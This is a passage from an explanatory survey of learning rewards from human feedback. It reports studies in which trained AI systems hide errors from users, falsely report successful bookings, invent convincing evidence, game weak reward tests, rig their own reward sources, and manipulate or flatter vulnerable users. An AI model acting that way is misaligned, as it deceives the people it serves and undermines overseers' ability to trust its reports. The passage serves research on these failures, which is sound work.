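A learner could also look inside the person's decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that loses only if he holds one particular pair, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that he is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he probably does hold it. The two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which estimate she used, but only if variables with names like "Bob's behaviour" represent what their names suggest, and in a human brain someone would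 first have to find the variables.

### Ties between specifications

Specification inference can also be ambiguous. In the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a formula affects the likelihood only through how often the demonstrations satisfy it and how often random actions do. Two formulas that match on both rates get the same score, even if they mean different things.

Suppose a robot starts between a patch of lava on its left and an equally large patch of mud on its right, with a charger straight ahead. Random actions avoid the lava 60% of the time and, by symmetry, avoid the mud 60% of the time. The trainer always walks straight to the charger. After five demonstrations, "avoid lava" and "avoid mud" each score (1/0.6)⁵, or about 13. After 50, each scores about 120 billion. More demonstrations strengthen the evidence that the trainer is avoiding something, but they don't show what.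 If "avoid both" is also a candidate, it scores higher than either, because random actions satisfy it less often. The learner would then forbid the mud even if the trainer had never considered it.

The later causal version can break some ties because it also considers the risks the trainer chose to take. But if every possible trajectory on a map satisfies both formulas or neither, no method can use demonstrations from that map to tell the formulas apart. The difference may still matter on another map, where a trajectory could satisfy only one of them, just as rewards for impossible steps matter once those steps become possible.

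### Choosing the environment

On a different map, with lava across the direct route and mud elsewhere, the trainer's path would show whether she minds lava. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee based on this idea. They split the reward in each task into a known part, specific to the task, and an unknown part θ, which the person brings to every task, such as concern for safety. θ gives each state a value between −1 and 1.

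If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by bisection. Suppose θ is −0.3 for having the dog in the flower bed and 0 for the path beside it. The dog can stay in the bed or move to the path, and the learner offers a treat of known value for staying:

1. With no treat, the trainer moves the dog. θ must be between −1 and 0.
2. With a treat worth 0.5, she leaves it there. θ is at least −0.5.
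3. With a treat worth 0.25, she moves it again. θ is between −0.5 and −0.25.

After seven tasks the error is below 0.01. The learner can run this search for all states at once, so the number of tasks grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Because the treats have known values, the learner can also recover the scale of the rewards, which it cannot do from demonstrations in a single task. Only a constant added to every state's reward remains undetermined, and it does not change behaviour in this setting.

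If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never identify θ, because it could face the same task every day and just copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's policy falls short by more than ε and the person demonstrates a better one. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for θ and plans as if θ were at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown numbers, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, whatever the sequence of tasks.

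These results resolve the ambiguity from watching one task, but they assume that the trainer demonstrates optimally. If the trainer consistently gives treats half their proper weight, the bisection converges just as quickly, but on −0.6 instead of −0.3.

### Modelling what the trainer believes

A rational trainer may also be mistaken about what happened. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system that takes such praise at face value is rewarded for appearing to succeed, even when it fails.

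Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assign the praise to what the trainer believes she saw. They describe each trajectory by the strength of a set of features, and assume that the trainer attaches a value v to each feature. The true return and her feedback are then

return = Σ (actual strength × v),

feedback = Σ (believed strength × v).

Suppose a human trainer gives feedback of 1 because she believes the hand has grasped the ball, when it is only hovering in front of the ball. If the learner has a correct model of her belief, it infers that grasping is worth 1. The actual strength of grasping was 0, so the learner assigns hovering a reward of 0.

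A trainer's feedback may leave the values of individual features ambiguous. If she always believes that a grasped ball has also been lifted, her feedback of 1 gives only the sum of the values of grasping and lifting, and the learner cannot tell what grasping without lifting is worth. One more video in which she believes the ball was grasped but not lifted, with feedback of 0.4, would show that grasping is worth 0.4 and lifting 0.6. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features possible in the environment is a weighted sum of combinations that she believes she has seen.

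The method requires the learner to know the trainer's features and beliefs, which is a demanding requirement. Lang and Forré relax it by allowing a different set of features, provided that the learner's model can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, but the proposal is preliminary and they leave practical testing to future work. They also assume, for simplicity, that the trainer can state her feedback as an exact number.

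### Small errors and large regret

Even if the signals identify the objective, a learner trained on finite data will get it slightly wrong, and a small error does not guarantee a small loss. For example, if one reward function gives 0.001 for home and −0.001 for the flower bed and another gives the reverse, the two differ by at most 0.002 on any step but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

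The average error on the training data can be just as misleading. Suppose a language model has 1,000 possible answers to a prompt, equally common in the data, with true rewards from 0 to 1. A reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but assigns a reward of 2 to the other, a harmful answer whose true reward is 0. Its average error is only 0.002, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer and so gets the lowest possible true reward.

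A low enough average error does guarantee low regret. If every answer makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is ε, the policy's regret is at most ε/m. This is because the policy prefers a worse answer to the best one only if the errors on those two answers add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. With 1,000 equally common answers, the average error has to be below 0.0001 to guarantee regret under 0.1. Language models have far more possible answers, most of which never appear in the data, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for them.

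A KL penalty helps only if it is strong. If the reference policy gives each answer equally often, a penalty of τ = 0.1 still lets the trained policy give the harmful answer over 95% of the time. With τ = 1, it gives the harmful answer less than 1% of the time, but training can then raise the probability of a perfect answer relative to a worthless one by a factor of at most 2.7.

An imperfect learned reward is rarely guaranteed to be safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return, and show that such proxies are usually unavailable. Good results during training also don't show that a reward function captures the intended task, because it may work only for the policy that learned alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney,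 Duan and colleagues used learned reward functions to train new policies from scratch, and report failures in both small tabular environments and continuous control.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

These are the main guarantees and what they require:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| COACH | Converges to a local optimum | Feedback matches the action value or advantage on average, apart from an offset for each state |
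| Feature matching | Return within ε of the trainer's in the same environment | The reward is a weighted sum of known features |
| Copying with logarithmic loss | Shortfall does not grow with the task's length if total reward and policy complexity stay fixed | The learner can represent the trainer's policy, and she always acts the same way in the same state |
| DAgger | Extra cost grows linearly with the task's length | Mistakes are recoverable, and the learner can copy the trainer's labels accurately |
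| Inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann trainer | Finds the reward function up to shaping and redistribution | Unlimited data, and a correct model of the trainer and environment |
| Noisy comparisons | Find the reward for every possible step | Unlimited comparisons of clips of any length, with mistakes that follow the Boltzmann formula |
| Specification inference by success rates | Finds a highest-scoring formula on the list, possibly tied with others | The trainer does at least as well as random actions, and the list contains the right formula |
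| Repeated inverse reinforcement learning, learner chooses tasks | Finds the reward function to within ε in about log(1/ε) tasks | The trainer demonstrates optimally |
| Repeated inverse reinforcement learning, any tasks | At most about d² log(d/ε) mistakes | The trainer notices each mistake and demonstrates optimally |
| Human belief model | Finds the return of every trajectory | The learner knows the trainer's features and beliefs, and her beliefs cover every possible combination of features |

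## When the learner influences the trainer

Most of these guarantees treat the trainer's objective as fixed and out of the learner's reach. But the learner acts in the same world as its trainer, and its behaviour can affect her feedback in several ways:

- It can change her feedback without changing her objective. A trainer who praises a clumsy dog for a safe detour and scolds a skilled one for the same detour may want the same walk both times.
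- It can change what she sees or believes. If the dog tramples the flowers only when she is looking at her phone, she will praise walks that she would otherwise scold.
- It can change what she wants, or what the learning process will conclude that she wants. She may grow fond of muddy paws and stop caring about the flowers. Or the dog may seek approval only from her brother, who never cared about them.

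If the learner changes only the trainer's feedback, an observation model that includes the learner's policy can correct for the change. If the learner changes her beliefs, the model also has to include what she saw. If the learner changes what she wants, there may be no single objective left to infer.

### What the trainer does not see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study trainers who compare attempts without seeing everything that happened. The trainer sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o) about which trajectory s produced it. She then prefers the attempt with the higher expected return under her beliefs. Standard training on comparisons assumes that she saw everything, so what it learns is the apparent return

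G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o(s)) G(s′),

summing over the trajectories s′ that she considers possible. G is the true return, and o(s) is what she sees when s happens. The policy then learns to look good to her.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, and a failure with an error message is worth −4. A failure with the message hidden is worth −6, because she doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the assistant never tries, the result is worth 0 and the log is empty.

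The assistant should install the software openly, because that averages 1 and hiding errors averages 0. But an empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values an empty log at −0.6, and hiding errors appears to average (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7. The assistant will learn to hide errors unless she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above two-thirds.

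Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learner can also make the opposite mistake, overjustification, in which it gives up real value to stop people from underestimating its performance. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and normally prints nothing, while a long log that proves it succeeded annoys the user and lowers the value to 4. If the user believes that silence means success only 10% of the time, silence looks worth 0.5 to them, which is less than 4, so the assistant learns to print the long log.

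Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observations. Under this assumption, they prove that a policy that maximises the apparent return but not the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximises the true return but not the apparent one.

A trainer who knew the learner's policy would not have this problem. If the user knew that the assistant always hides errors, she would interpret every empty log as a failure, and the apparent average would equal the true one. Lang and colleagues consider such a trainer unrealistic, since she would also need to reason perfectly about the environment. Still, the result is an argument for policy-dependent feedback, because a trainer who keeps interpreting empty logs the same way while the assistant learns to hide errors becomes less accurate as training continues.

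One remedy is to give the learner a model of the trainer's beliefs, an approach that Lang and Forré later extended. In four tests on small simulated examples, standard training never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The remaining failure comes from a general problem, which is that feedback can fit more than one reward function. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the learner can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from her comparisons. It could assign a huge reward to success with suppressed messages, fit all her comparisons, and keep suppressing messages. If her feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred return.

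Developers could instead pay for a full inspection of some attempts, though this is expensive. They could also let the trainer query the learner for information it has, but nobody has a reliable way to get truthful answers.

### More convincing, but not more correct

People who see everything may still lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback leads models to exploit this lack of time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

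For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgements. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

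| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. They had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model.

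The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people tried. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

The programming result is less surprising given that no person supplied the reward. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's scores agreed with people's judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

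They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this applies to ordinary training. They report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

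If Chandna and colleagues are right, the human study still shows that people can fail to notice when a model exploits a badly flawed reward, but not that standard training on human feedback usually produces such a model. They reran only one experiment, so the results of the others are in doubt but have not been refuted.

### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that can choose where its answer comes from can get a convenient one without deceiving anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that keep learning their reward function while they maximise it. The paper describes a learning process by P(R|h), the probability the process gives to reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

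In their main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts the reward function for whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier, so the answer "banker" leads to a reward of 10 and "doctor" to a reward of 1. The effect of choosing a parent depends on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
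|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | It can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the answer | Riggable |

If the child knows that the parents disagree in this way and maximises the reward it ends up with, it asks its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because its decision to ask her already determined its career.

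A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, which the learner cannot choose:

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h),

summing over the possible environments. The learner's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h|π) Σ P(R|h) R,

summing over histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π, and stays the same for every way of continuing from any point. When the parents answer independently, the expected reward function is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. But the process is still influenceable. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the family settles which career is right.

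Armstrong and colleagues prove the following:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- Every unriggable process has the same expected reward function, after every history, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. The two therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.
- If the process is unriggable, an optimal learner never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every reward function it might learn.
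- If the process is riggable, relabelling the reward functions in some way will make an optimal learner pick such a policy.

The child example illustrates the last result. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have given it 10 instead of 9 if banking is right, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is right.

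Unriggability alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. Swapping doesn't change the probability that the program will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program swaps.

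The researchers trained agents with Q-learning in a small grid containing both parents, money worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask either. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely and went straight for the money, for which it calculated an expected reward of 4.9. Since medicine was the right career, its true reward was −0.1. An agent that accepted the answer in advance went for the stethoscope and received 0.9.

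The agent that accepted the answer used the paper's remedy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers fix a default policy, such as "go to the mother", and define the right reward function as the one the learning process would have reached under that policy. The learner can investigate what the mother would have said, but it cannot change the answer by going elsewhere.

The remedy requires the learner to predict events that may never happen. Designers have to define "mother" and "ask" precisely enough for a machine and choose the default policy, which determines whose answer counts. The most serious drawback is that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A trainer who wants to correct a misunderstanding later therefore has to give up some protection against a learner that steers her corrections.

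Common methods for training on comparisons avoid some of this because each policy update maximises reward under the current reward model, not the one developers will fit later. The policy can still affect the later model by influencing the people who provide the data for it.

### Changing what the trainer wants

A system that talks to people every day may change their preferences as well as their answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to model this change. A person's cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and she evaluates each step with the reward function R_θ. The learner's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

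For example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The system therefore converts Bob against his initial wishes, and he ends up satisfied.

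No policy in this example is best under both of Bob's reward functions. It is tempting to say that only his original preferences count, but the mathematics doesn't say so. If the system had persuaded Bob to take up exercise, which he hated at first and then loved, the numbers could be the same and most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count:

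| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | The system can ignore all her earlier objections |
| Those she has at the start | She cannot change her mind |
| Those she would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her in undesirable ways |
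| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those she has at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice, and the system may still lead her away from it |
| All those she might come to have, with no action that any of them ranks below inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

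Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems to the first row. They liken the standard way of training chatbots on comparisons to the second, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They also put TAMER in the first row, but TAMER chooses the action with the highest immediate feedback, so it would not accept −100 from Bob now to get his praise later.

A specification inferred once and never revised belongs in the third row. The learner cannot get a more convenient formula by influencing the trainer, but the formula also stays the same if her preferences change. A system that optimizes for fixed preferences can still change people. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although this scores −10 per step under his new preferences.

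Shortening the planning horizon has mixed effects. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait brings immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, even if designers know every preference a person could have and how each one develops. Designers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable or build systems that do very little.

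### Training on user ratings

Chatbot users rate answers for free with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers with very good ratings and away from answers with very bad ones. They note that companies had already begun to retrain models on feedback from real users in a similar way.

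The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure about a risky action, such as trying a drug, gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
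- In political conversations, it learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The false bookings are deceptive inflation, because the user rates a result she cannot see. The advice on risky actions goes further because it changes what the user does, and so how she feels when she next rates the model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the simulation is unrealistic.

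Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore reran the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable users and others. The model learned to target the vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it behaved normally with everyone else.

Training on user approval can reward a model for harming users even when only a small minority are vulnerable. If 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100%. The extra two points come entirely from harming the people least able to resist, and a developer who looked at the average would see a slight improvement.

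Vulnerable users were fairly easy to recognise in the simulation, because another model wrote background details implying that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users give less obvious clues, though a chatbot with a long memory of its conversations might notice them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a second language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

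A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated evaluations and trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.
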